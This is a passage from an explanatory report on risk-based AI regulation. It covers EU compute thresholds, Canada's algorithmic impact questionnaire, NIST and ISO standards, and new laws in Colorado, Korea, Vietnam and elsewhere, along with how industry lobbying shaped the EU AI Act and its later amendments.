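The second complaint has grown stronger with time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. By outside estimates, training the model it was built on took about a third as much computation as the European threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026,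 less than a twentieth of the threshold. The threshold also covers only training. A developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer on each question, and that extra computation isn't counted.

Wang and Barocas also worry that such thresholds cover harmless software, like climate models that need vast computation. The EU law mostly avoids this problem because its threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

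The case for counting computation is that the alternatives are worse when officials have to decide. They can't test a model that a company has not finished training, and a company that suspects its model is dangerous has a reason not to investigate closely. Computation is easy to measure, and the company knows the amount months ahead. The largest training runs have also tended to produce the most capable models, though a big run can fail.

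That makes the 10^25 threshold a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, much as Britain's Health and Safety Executive used a numerical rating to decide which factories to visit. It is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and the Act does not use it as one, since the provider still has to test the model and assess its risks. The greater danger is that a model below the threshold goes unexamined. The law relies on the Commission to designate such models, with alerts from a panel of independent scientists.

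The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold and add other indicators when necessary to keep up with the technology. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, still gives the original threshold.

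## How did risk-based AI rules take shape outside the European Union?

Canadian officials were scoring government software by risk two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Several later laws borrow from the EU, in places almost word for word, while the main American and international standards on AI grew out of corporate risk management. As a result, "risk-based" means rather different things in Canada, South Korea and Colorado.

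### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It binds federal departments but not private companies, and covers systems that make or support an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes an administrative decision as any decision that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A program that helps officers decide who gets a work permit would be covered.

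The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it uses an automated decision system. The department must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The assessment is an online questionnaire with scored answers. The current version, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The questions cover topics such as the kind of decision, the data, how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. The points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the impact level.

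| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | What the department must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little, brief and reversible | Publish the assessment |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and probably reversible | Also get a peer review and notify the people affected |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | Also have a person make the final decision, and get approval from the department's head |
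| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | Also get approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool that helps manage the workload of employment insurance claims. The tool scored 30 points for risk, which is 18 per cent on the current scale and well inside Level I, so the department does not need a peer review or have to notify claimants. The same score would be 24 per cent on an earlier scale, which has a maximum of 126 points according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

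Safeguards can lower the score. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points (62 of the 77) deducts 15 per cent from its risk points. The insurance tool earned 29 safeguard points, so its score stayed at 30. The deduction can move a tool near a boundary to a lower level. A tool with 48 risk points, or 28 per cent, is in Level II, but the deduction leaves it with about 41 points, or 24 per cent. That puts it in Level I, so it no longer needs a peer review.

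The questionnaire's points add up, so one alarming answer may barely raise the total if the others are reassuring. A system could make an irreversible decision about a few people and still land in a low level if its data are simple and its algorithm is easy to explain. Departments also fill in the questionnaire about their own projects, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) found the same reliance on self-assessment in similar tools from Dubai and Ghana. The main check is publication, which the GDPR does not require and which lets claimants and journalists read what officials wrote.

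In 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have extended risk-based duties to private companies with "high-impact" systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

### Principles and management standards

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles, and 42 governments signed up. Under the Principles, AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable, and those who build or run a system should manage its risks systematically at every stage of its life. The Principles contain no risk tiers or bans, and no authority enforces them.

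The OECD's advice was close to what large companies already did, or said they did, under ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2009. Firms use it for everything from currency losses to fires. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This is broader than the AI Act's combination of likelihood and severity, and it also differs in focus, because the objectives are the organisation's own. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan harms the applicant whatever the bank's objectives are, but under ISO 31000 the refusal is a risk to manage only if those objectives include fair lending or avoiding lawsuits.

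The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted this kind of management to AI. Congress ordered the work in a law enacted in January 2021, three months before the Commission published its draft AI Act, and NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital could apply them to a program that predicts which patients will miss appointments so that staff can double-book the slots.

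To govern, the hospital decides who answers for the program and who can switch it off. To map, it works out how staff will use the predictions and whom they could hurt, such as a patient with no car who has missed appointments before and now waits two hours when she arrives. To measure, it counts errors, and might find that 400 of every 1,000 patients whom the program expects to stay away turn up. To manage, it acts on the finding, for instance by phoning those patients with a reminder and leaving their slots alone. It then repeats these steps, since a new bus route or a new version of the program could change the figures.

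The framework sets no limit for judging whether 400 is too many for the hospital. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation and any laws that apply to it. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI with twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions, but no limit there either.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same thinking to the whole organisation. A firm sets policies, carries them out, checks the results and corrects them, with 38 controls to consider. It can hire an accredited body to certify this system, usually for three years with annual audits. Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the certificate covers the organisation's processes, while law, contract or context defines high or unacceptable risk. A firm can therefore hold the certificate and still sell a bad product, much as the breast-implant maker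 PIP did with its certified quality system.

Legislators can give such standards legal force. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself in court by showing that it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Letting companies set their own limits is harmless when the standards are only advice, but it matters much more when following them gives a company a defense against the attorney general.

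### Binding laws compared

The laws below, one of them a bill and one a treaty, all tie duties to how much an AI system could harm people.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Regulator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Software that materially influences decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care or public benefits | Notice, explanation after a bad outcome, correction of data, human review | State attorney general | Signed May 2026; duties start 1 January 2027 |
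| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "High-impact" AI in listed areas such as hiring, lending and health care | Risk management, explanation, human oversight; labels on AI-generated content | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | High, medium or low risk, as classified by the provider | For high risk, conformity assessment, risk management and human oversight | Ministry of Science and Technology | In force since March 2026, with extra time for older systems |
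| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Banned uses with "excessive" risk, and a list of high-risk uses | Impact assessment, human oversight, rights to an explanation and a review | Several regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the Chamber of Deputies |
| Council of Europe, Framework Convention on AI | AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | States must provide for risk and impact assessments, oversight and remedies | Each state's own | Open for signature since September 2024; takes effect after five ratifications |

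The laws use similar headings but differ greatly in strength. The maximum fine under the Korean act is 30 million won, less than €20,000, while a company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules risks a fine of €15 million or more. Korea also has safety duties for very large models, but its training threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU, wrote its convention for governments. They must cover AI that public bodies use, but each can decide how to deal with private companies.

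Vietnam lets providers classify their own systems, which the EU allows only for the exemptions in Article 6(3). Vietnamese providers have a clear incentive to choose "medium", though the ministry can check their classifications.

### How Colorado changed its mind

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, but it replaced the law before it took effect. The 2024 act covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users also had to carry out impact assessments. The act was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

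On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI act. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences between races and sexes, yet exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the act that summer. Senators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, both chambers had passed it by 12 May with seven votes against, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

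Colorado's new act applies to any computer program that processes personal data and materially influences a decision in one of seven areas. For example, a letting agency in Denver that uses a program to score and rank applicants must post a clear notice saying so. If the agency rejects an applicant because of a low score, it has 30 days to explain the decision, and the program's part in it, in plain language. The applicant can then have a false eviction record corrected. She can also ask for a review by a trained person with the power to overturn the decision, though the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She cannot demand a correction of the score itself, because the act exempts predictions and scores.

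The agency no longer has to study beforehand whether the program treats some groups worse. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the requirements that legislators dropped, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that they also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. In effect, Colorado still singles out high-risk uses, but it has replaced most of the risk management with rights that individuals can use only after a decision has gone against them.

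The act exempts a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets it or sets it up for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them, so most of these chatbots are not covered. In 2022, EU ministers were willing to accept a similar exemption for systems whose instructions ruled out such uses, but they later agreed to regulate the models directly.

The attorney general's detailed rules are due on 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. In a letter titled *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

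### Washington against the states

President Donald Trump singled out Colorado's 2024 act in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. It also asked for a federal law to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or state governments' own use of AI.

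A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and by late November 2026 Congress had not done so either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts so far. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the FTC has no such power, and no court had settled the matter.

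In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Their later bill, H.R. 9925, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. California and New York have placed these kinds of duties on frontier developers. The bill would spare state rules for businesses that use AI, so Colorado's letting agency would still have to explain its decisions. In November Trahan proposed that stricter state laws should survive. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes that version more likely to pass there.

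The federal pressure has worked without a statute or a court judgment. Colorado's legislators changed their AI law while xAI's lawsuit was pending, though companies were also pressuring them and they had already delayed the law before the suit.

### Japan, Britain and China

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no risk tiers and no fines. Under the law, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice. But in guidelines published a year earlier, the government advises businesses to match their precautions to the size of the risk. Japan therefore uses the same method as NIST's framework and differs from the EU mainly in not enforcing it. A Japanese company that ignores the guidelines may still break older laws on privacy or product safety.

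British ministers decided in 2023 not to write a general AI law. They gave existing regulators five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. This approach rejects the EU's tiers but still relies on risk, because regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner already use it to decide where to focus. In 2024 a new government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

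China's approach is further from the European model, but it also sorts AI by danger. Between 2021 and 2023, its regulators wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. The strictest requirements apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, whose providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules for generative AI also call for supervision by class and grade. China and the EU differ in what they count as harm. Chinese officials treat content that threatens the state's political control as a major hazard, while the EU law has no such category. Chinese officials also review public chatbots before launch, while providers in the EU do not need permission to release a general-purpose model.

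### Did Brussels set the pattern?

The American legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world the "Brussels effect". Other governments may copy an EU law (the *de jure* effect), or companies may follow it everywhere because separate versions of a product cost too much (the *de facto* effect). The GDPR is the usual example of both. When EU governments approved the AI Act, they hoped it would have the same influence and announced that it could set a global standard.

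The dates rule out some of the influence that the EU is said to have had on AI rules elsewhere. Canada's directive and the OECD Principles both came before the EU's expert group first recommended risk classes in June 2019. NIST's framework began with an act that Congress passed before the Commission published its draft. In one case the EU followed the OECD, which revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. EU negotiators put a nearly identical definition in the AI Act.

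Laws and bills from 2024 onwards borrowed from the EU's AI Act, though they took its lists and vocabulary more readily than its fines. Colorado's first act used the term "high-risk" and exempted software that performs a "narrow procedural task" or detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, both phrases from Article 6(3) of the AI Act. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks survives in the 2026 version. Brazil's bill has a banned category and a list of high-risk uses, and Vietnam's law has conformity assessments. Korea's list of high-impact areas overlaps heavily with Annex III of the AI Act, but the Korean act bans nothing and puts at least as much weight on promoting the industry.

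It is too early to measure the effect on companies, because the EU's high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts it will be large. Firms such as Apple and Google applied the GDPR's standards worldwide because data flows are hard to split by country, but the maker of a hiring tool can easily sell one version in Paris and another in Chicago. Crum adds that the AI Act is hard to copy because it mostly sets procedures and leaves the standards for later.

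His point about separate versions is stronger for applications than for general-purpose models. A developer trains a model once, at great cost, and if it tests that model for dangerous abilities in order to satisfy the AI Office, customers everywhere get the tested model. A *de facto* effect is therefore more likely for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which depart from regulating by use. Even so, a company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

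A wider *de jure* effect would also have a drawback. Crum cites Marco Almada and Anca Radu, who argue that the AI Act tries to protect fundamental rights with tools made for product safety. Countries that copied the Act would also copy this mismatch.

Crum prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, which the scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed. In this view, each government tries its own approach to a problem that nobody understands well, watches how the others get on, and copies what seems to work, without any government setting the rules for the others. This explains the mixture of tiers, questionnaires and voluntary frameworks better than a theory of imitation does. It also explains why the AI Act has separate schemes for uses and for models, which Crum sees as the EU keeping its options open.

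The theory does not explain as well how governments have changed their minds. Learning from experiments requires results, and Colorado repealed its first act before the act had produced any. Goodwin lists the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay the high-risk rules among the concerns that led Colorado to set up the committee behind its new law, but EU negotiators reached that agreement on 7 May, six days after the Colorado bill appeared. Colorado legislators could instead have had in mind the Commission's proposal for the delay, made the previous November. If so, they were copying a postponement before either place had evidence about whether the rules protected anybody.

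## Who promoted the risk-based approach to AI, and what did they want from it?

By April 2021, when the European Commission proposed its AI law, companies, consumer groups, expert panels and many governments had already asked for rules based on risk. "Risk-based" usually meant sorting uses of AI into classes with different duties, as medical device law does, but some companies meant something closer to enterprise risk management, in which each firm judges the risks of its own products. Some supporters hoped that sorting AI into classes would leave most of it alone, while others saw it as the best chance of getting binding rules at all.

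### What the Commission wanted

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who was the Act's lead author, told IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's magazine, that the Commission wanted one set of rules for the whole EU so that AI products could circulate freely. He said it also thought companies and citizens would trust those products only if they met minimum standards. EY's short profile *Gabriele Mazzini* quotes him as saying, "If you can trust that the technology won't harm you, then you'll adopt it." On its website, the Commission likewise expects trustworthy AI to give citizens the confidence to accept the technology and businesses a reason to develop it.

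Tiers suit this reasoning. Patients may refuse a diagnosis by software that nobody has checked, so strict rules for diagnostic tools could increase their sales. Nobody needs a certificate to trust a spam filter, so rules for spam filters would only add costs. Asked about regulation and innovation, Margrethe Vestager, one of the two commissioners who presented the draft law, said that "my main worry is that we will refrain from using artificial intelligence". The quotation comes from *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence and has gathered most of the public evidence on lobbying over the AI Act.

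Schyns found that nearly half of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group, which advised the Commission, represented businesses, including Google and IBM. Nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to large technology companies. Andrea Renda, a prominent member, held a "Google Chair" at the College of Europe and worked at CEPS, the think tank that later led the study behind the Commission's impact assessment. Renda saw no conflict of interest, and the Commission did not think such ties serious enough to exclude anybody. Another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had deleted the "red lines" from its ethics guidelines, and called the result "ethics-washing". But the group soon recommended precaution against "unacceptable" risks, and the Act banned some practices, so the group's business members cannot have got everything they wanted.

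Experts outside the group also made a commercial case for safety. The *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, from the research group GovAI, argued that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that a European AI industry would depend on.

### Precision regulation

In January 2020, a month before the White Paper, IBM called for "precision regulation" of AI. It wanted a company's responsibilities to depend on how risky an application was and on whether the company provided the system or owned and operated it. Each company would first estimate the possible harm, but only higher-risk uses would need a detailed assessment, which would be open to auditors. IBM also wanted companies to appoint an AI ethics official, tell people when they were dealing with AI, explain important decisions and test for bias.

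IBM did not think this needed many new laws. It suggested that companies could test for bias by following agreed standards, "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". It wanted governments to rely on bodies like CENELEC, a European standards organisation, and to protect companies from some lawsuits if they certified that they followed good practice. To show public support, IBM reported that 70 per cent of Europeans and 62 per cent of Americans preferred a precision approach, while less than 10 per cent in either region backed broad regulation of technology. The survey contrasted "precision" with its opposite, which was likely to favour precision.

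Jean-Marc Leclerc, who co-wrote the proposal, had been a policy director at DIGITALEUROPE from 2013 to 2015, when the trade association was pressing for risk-based duties in the GDPR with much the same argument. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also called for regulation in the *Financial Times* in January 2020, provided that it was proportionate and weighed possible harms against social benefits.

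### Fourteen governments

In October 2020 Denmark and 13 other member states, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, sent the Commission a joint paper. They wanted a narrow high-risk category, with a clear method that considered both how likely and how severe a harm would be. For most AI they preferred "soft law", such as voluntary labels and standards. They feared that heavy rules would hold back European firms.

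Germany did not sign. That summer it had asked for stricter rules than the White Paper proposed, because a test based on sector and use would miss some dangerous systems. German ministers became less strict once they had an AI industry to protect. By November 2023 they, along with France and Italy, were opposing binding rules for foundation models, and in 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz led the campaign to relax the rules for industrial AI.

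### Getting binding rules at all

After the German government's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-level risk pyramid in October 2019, the German consumer federation vzbv urged European legislators to turn it into a binding regulation. In its *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission*, vzbv called for combining a risk-based approach with individual rights and a public supervisor, and for sector rules to fill in the details.

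If an online shop used a program to decide which customers may pay by instalments, IBM's plan would have the shop and the program's maker assess the risks themselves and keep the assessment for auditors. vzbv's plan would require a published risk assessment, including the program's logic and its effects on fairness. vzbv also wanted to extend the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to cases where a clerk formally decides but simply accepts the program's suggestion. Both plans are "risk-based", but a refused customer could do far more with vzbv's.

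Access Now, a digital rights organisation, argued in February 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights rather than risk. It said that people's rights do not become negotiable because a violation is unlikely or because the technology has benefits. It wanted some uses banned outright, and it wanted anyone who planned to use an AI system to show first, through a human rights impact assessment, that the system would not violate anybody's rights. For example, a landlord might use a program to decide whose repairs come first. Access Now would have required the landlord to assess the program before using it. The AI Act does not, because this use is not on its high-risk list, even if the program always puts tenants who write poor German last.

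Its proposal would have created a lot of paperwork for harmless software, and avoiding that is the usual argument for tiers. When the Commission chose tiers anyway, most rights groups argued about what belonged in them. According to Schyns, more than 100 organisations said the draft's bans and high-risk duties did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left in the European Parliament proposed treating any system with undetermined uses as high-risk.

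### Counting meetings

Members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI by mid-January 2023. Schyns sorted them by type of organisation.

| Lobbyist | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public bodies and governments | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society groups | 130 | 13% |
| Universities, think tanks and research institutes | 127 | 13% |
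| Unspecified | 36 | 4% |

Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* updated the count for 2023. By 12 October, members of the European Parliament had recorded another 277 meetings, two-thirds of them (185) with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, including 84 with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society groups and one with academics.

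These figures undercount the meetings, because only members who led the work on a law had to report theirs, and some did so only after the Observatory contacted them. Assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report. Diplomats in the Council had no duty to record meetings either, so there is no comparable figure for the member states, which in 2023 were the main opponents of rules for models.

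The meeting counts are also weak evidence of influence. Members of the centre-right and liberal groups accounted for 61 per cent of the industry meetings but only 23 per cent of those with civil society. Lobbyists may have changed those members' minds or visited people who already agreed with them. Parliament, where industry's share of meetings is on record, took a much stricter position on foundation models than the Council did.

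Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports, based on the EU's transparency register, that the digital industry's annual lobbying budget rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. These figures cover lobbying on every digital law, not only the AI Act.

### "Not themselves high-risk"

When France proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, Google told the Commission that such systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that the AI Act's rules on data and human oversight would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. In a letter to the Czech government, which was then chairing the Council, Microsoft said it saw no need for a special section on general-purpose AI, and argued that nobody could comply with the high-risk rules without knowing what a tool was for. BusinessEurope complained that broad rules for these systems defied "the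 logic of the EU's risk-based approach". The US government sent the Council a similar objection in September 2022.

So the companies were using the risk-based approach to argue against regulating the makers of large models. When the German economy minister Robert Habeck stressed the Act's risk-based approach the following autumn, Vranken called that a "Big Tech talking point" in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. But some people with no commercial interest, such as Wang and Barocas, made a similar argument.

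Small firms had reason to disagree, since the duties that a model's maker avoids fall on the firms that build on the model. BSA, a trade association that Microsoft helped to create, organised a letter against the proposals in September 2022 and asked small firms to sign it. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that the alliance had advised its members not to sign because they would gain nothing. Allied for Startups did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, but it said it forms its positions with its member associations and that many European start-ups would also fall under the rules.

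In March 2023, the two members leading Parliament's work on the law proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year. By June, Parliament had settled on separate, lighter duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying, and it may be right, but the proposal's sponsors also needed a majority, and conservative members such as Axel Voss had publicly opposed the idea.

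Comparing the companies' requests, taken from papers that the Observatory obtained, with the Act of 2024 gives a mixed result.

| What companies asked for | Did they get it? |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI stays out of the high-risk tier (Google, 2022) | Yes, unless somebody turns it to a high-risk use |
| No special section on general-purpose AI (Microsoft, 2022) | No, the Act has a whole chapter |
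| Duties only for the most capable models (Microsoft, October 2023) | Partly, since all providers have some duties but only the top class must assess systemic risks |
| No compulsory checks by independent experts (Microsoft, 2023) | Mostly |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | No, providers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Companies decide whether a listed use is really high-risk | Yes, within the limits of Article 6(3) |

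The final request mattered most for the risk tiers. More than 100 civil society groups protested that it would let companies subject to the law decide whether the law applied to them, and Parliament's own lawyers also criticised the plan. Negotiators went ahead with a revised version.

Schyns predicted in early 2023 that strict duties for general-purpose AI were highly unlikely, which turned out to be too pessimistic. The Observatory showed that Microsoft had sent governments a paper on rules for "the most capable category of models" four days before the press reported that negotiators were discussing such a category. The timing suggests that Microsoft had good access to the talks, but it does not show that Microsoft proposed the category. Google was asking negotiators to reject it.

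The companies have mostly declined to discuss this. Google and Meta did not answer Schyns's questions, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" them. The Observatory's files mostly contain what companies chose to tell governments, whereas the tobacco papers that revealed British American Tobacco's campaign for risk assessment were internal records in which managers discussed their aims with one another.

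### Who shaped the AI Omnibus?

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the Commission's proposed changes to digital law with what companies had been requesting. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counted seven of the eight changes examined as close to the positions of large technology firms and their associations. Three of the changes concerned the AI Act.

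DIGITALEUROPE had asked for the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards appeared, and the Commission proposed a delay. DIGITALEUROPE and another association, Dot Europe, wanted companies that exempted themselves from the high-risk tier to be excused from registration, and the Commission proposed that too. Google had asked for permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in any AI system or model. The Commission proposed widening the existing permission, which covered only high-risk systems.

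The eight changes do resemble what companies asked for, but that doesn't show that lobbying caused them. Campaigners chose which changes to compare, and companies ask for so many things that any relaxation will match some request. The standards were also late, which was a reason for delay even without lobbying. The registration proposal is harder to explain without it, since filling in a form takes a company little effort. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a page that collects replies to such allegations, records no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft, while CCIA, another technology association, declined to comment. DIGITALEUROPE rejected the Observatory's claims, but the companies' published replies mostly concern a different report, about a planned consumer law.

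Parliament and the Council then changed the proposal. They kept the registration and allowed the use of sensitive data only where it was "strictly necessary", as the law firm Linklaters explains.

The largest new concession went to manufacturers. At the Hannover trade fair, Merz promised to free industrial AI from the AI Act's restrictions, and the German machinery association VDMA backed him, according to PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. Other governments resisted at first, and on 23 April Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the Council had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. Two weeks later, the negotiators agreed to exempt machinery from most of the high-risk rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) attributes this to intensive lobbying by Germany and by companies including Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment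 maker ASML. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) said the change reflected one of industry's main proposals.

In June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appointed Siemens chair Jim Hagemann Snabe as the EU's envoy for industrial AI. Critics saw a conflict of interest (Stan, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*).

Manufacturers had a legitimate complaint as well. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews with organisations that the Act affects, found that the overlap with laws on machinery, medical devices and finance caused real difficulty, especially for small firms. Medical device makers had the same complaint, but no chancellor campaigned for them and they got no exemption. DIGITALEUROPE said that 95 per cent of them were small or medium-sized companies.

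Few people were satisfied with the amendments to the AI Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). CCIA regretted a "missed opportunity", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. BEUC disliked much of the deal but welcomed the return of the register.

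The lobbying has since moved to the data protection half of the package. According to Duffy's *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (2026), a Meta lobbyist wrote to a Danish official in March 2026 to ask about reports that governments were dropping some of the Commission's proposals. In October the Council adopted a position that restored many of those proposals.

### Four explanations for the tiers

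Lobbying explains some details of the law better than it explains the choice of tiers. The expert group recommended risk classes in 2019, before the campaigns over general-purpose AI and the AI Omnibus began. Scholars of regulation have offered other reasons why governments regulate by risk.

The simplest explanation is that officials could not supervise all AI, so they sensibly concentrated on the uses that could do the most harm. If so, the high-risk list should follow evidence about how often and how badly systems fail, and change as the evidence does. The Commission did drop its test based on sector and use after respondents called two categories too crude, and leaving most AI alone saved a great deal of effort. But the evidence for the list was thin, and the AI Omnibus was not based on new findings about danger, apart from its ban on sexual deepfakes, which were plainly spreading.

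Another explanation is that regulators use risk to protect themselves from blame, as Henry Rothstein and colleagues argued about British inspectors. If so, we would expect officials to publish their criteria and openly tolerate some failures. The AI Act fits this explanation only in part. If an exempt system hurts somebody, officials can point out that the company classified it under Article 6(3). But national authorities and companies will take most of the blame for accidents, and the Commission officials who designed the tiers will take little. A fixed list also exposes its drafters to blame if a system they left off does serious harm.

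Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, thinks that neither explanation fully accounts for the Commission's interest in risk. For *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2024), she analysed documents about the Commission's AI policy and interviewed experts. She concludes that risk tiers helped the Commission to build and brand a common European market for AI. Nobody yet knew what "AI" was for the purposes of regulation, and the tiers divided it into categories that officials could treat differently. An earlier version, *Three worlds of risk regulation*, describes the results as three "worlds". Low-risk AI gets room for innovation, high-risk AI gets safeguards, and the EU acts as a strict watchdog over the uses it bans. The Commission can therefore promise both growth to companies and protection to citizens.

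If Paul is right, we would expect officials to justify the rules by the trust and sales they will bring, and to loosen them when they fear that Europe is falling behind. Statements by Mazzini and Vestager and on the Commission's website fit the first prediction. The AI Omnibus, which is presented as a way to simplify rules and support innovation, fits the second. The treaty article behind the Act, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of its internal market, also fits. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the EU can only legislate where a treaty allows it, and it uses the same article for many laws whose main purpose is safety.

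The weakness of Paul's theory is that it can explain almost any fact, since strict rules can be read as building the brand and lax ones as building the market. It would be easier to test if it predicted which tier each use would end up in. It is also about the Commission, but Parliament and the governments made many of the later changes.

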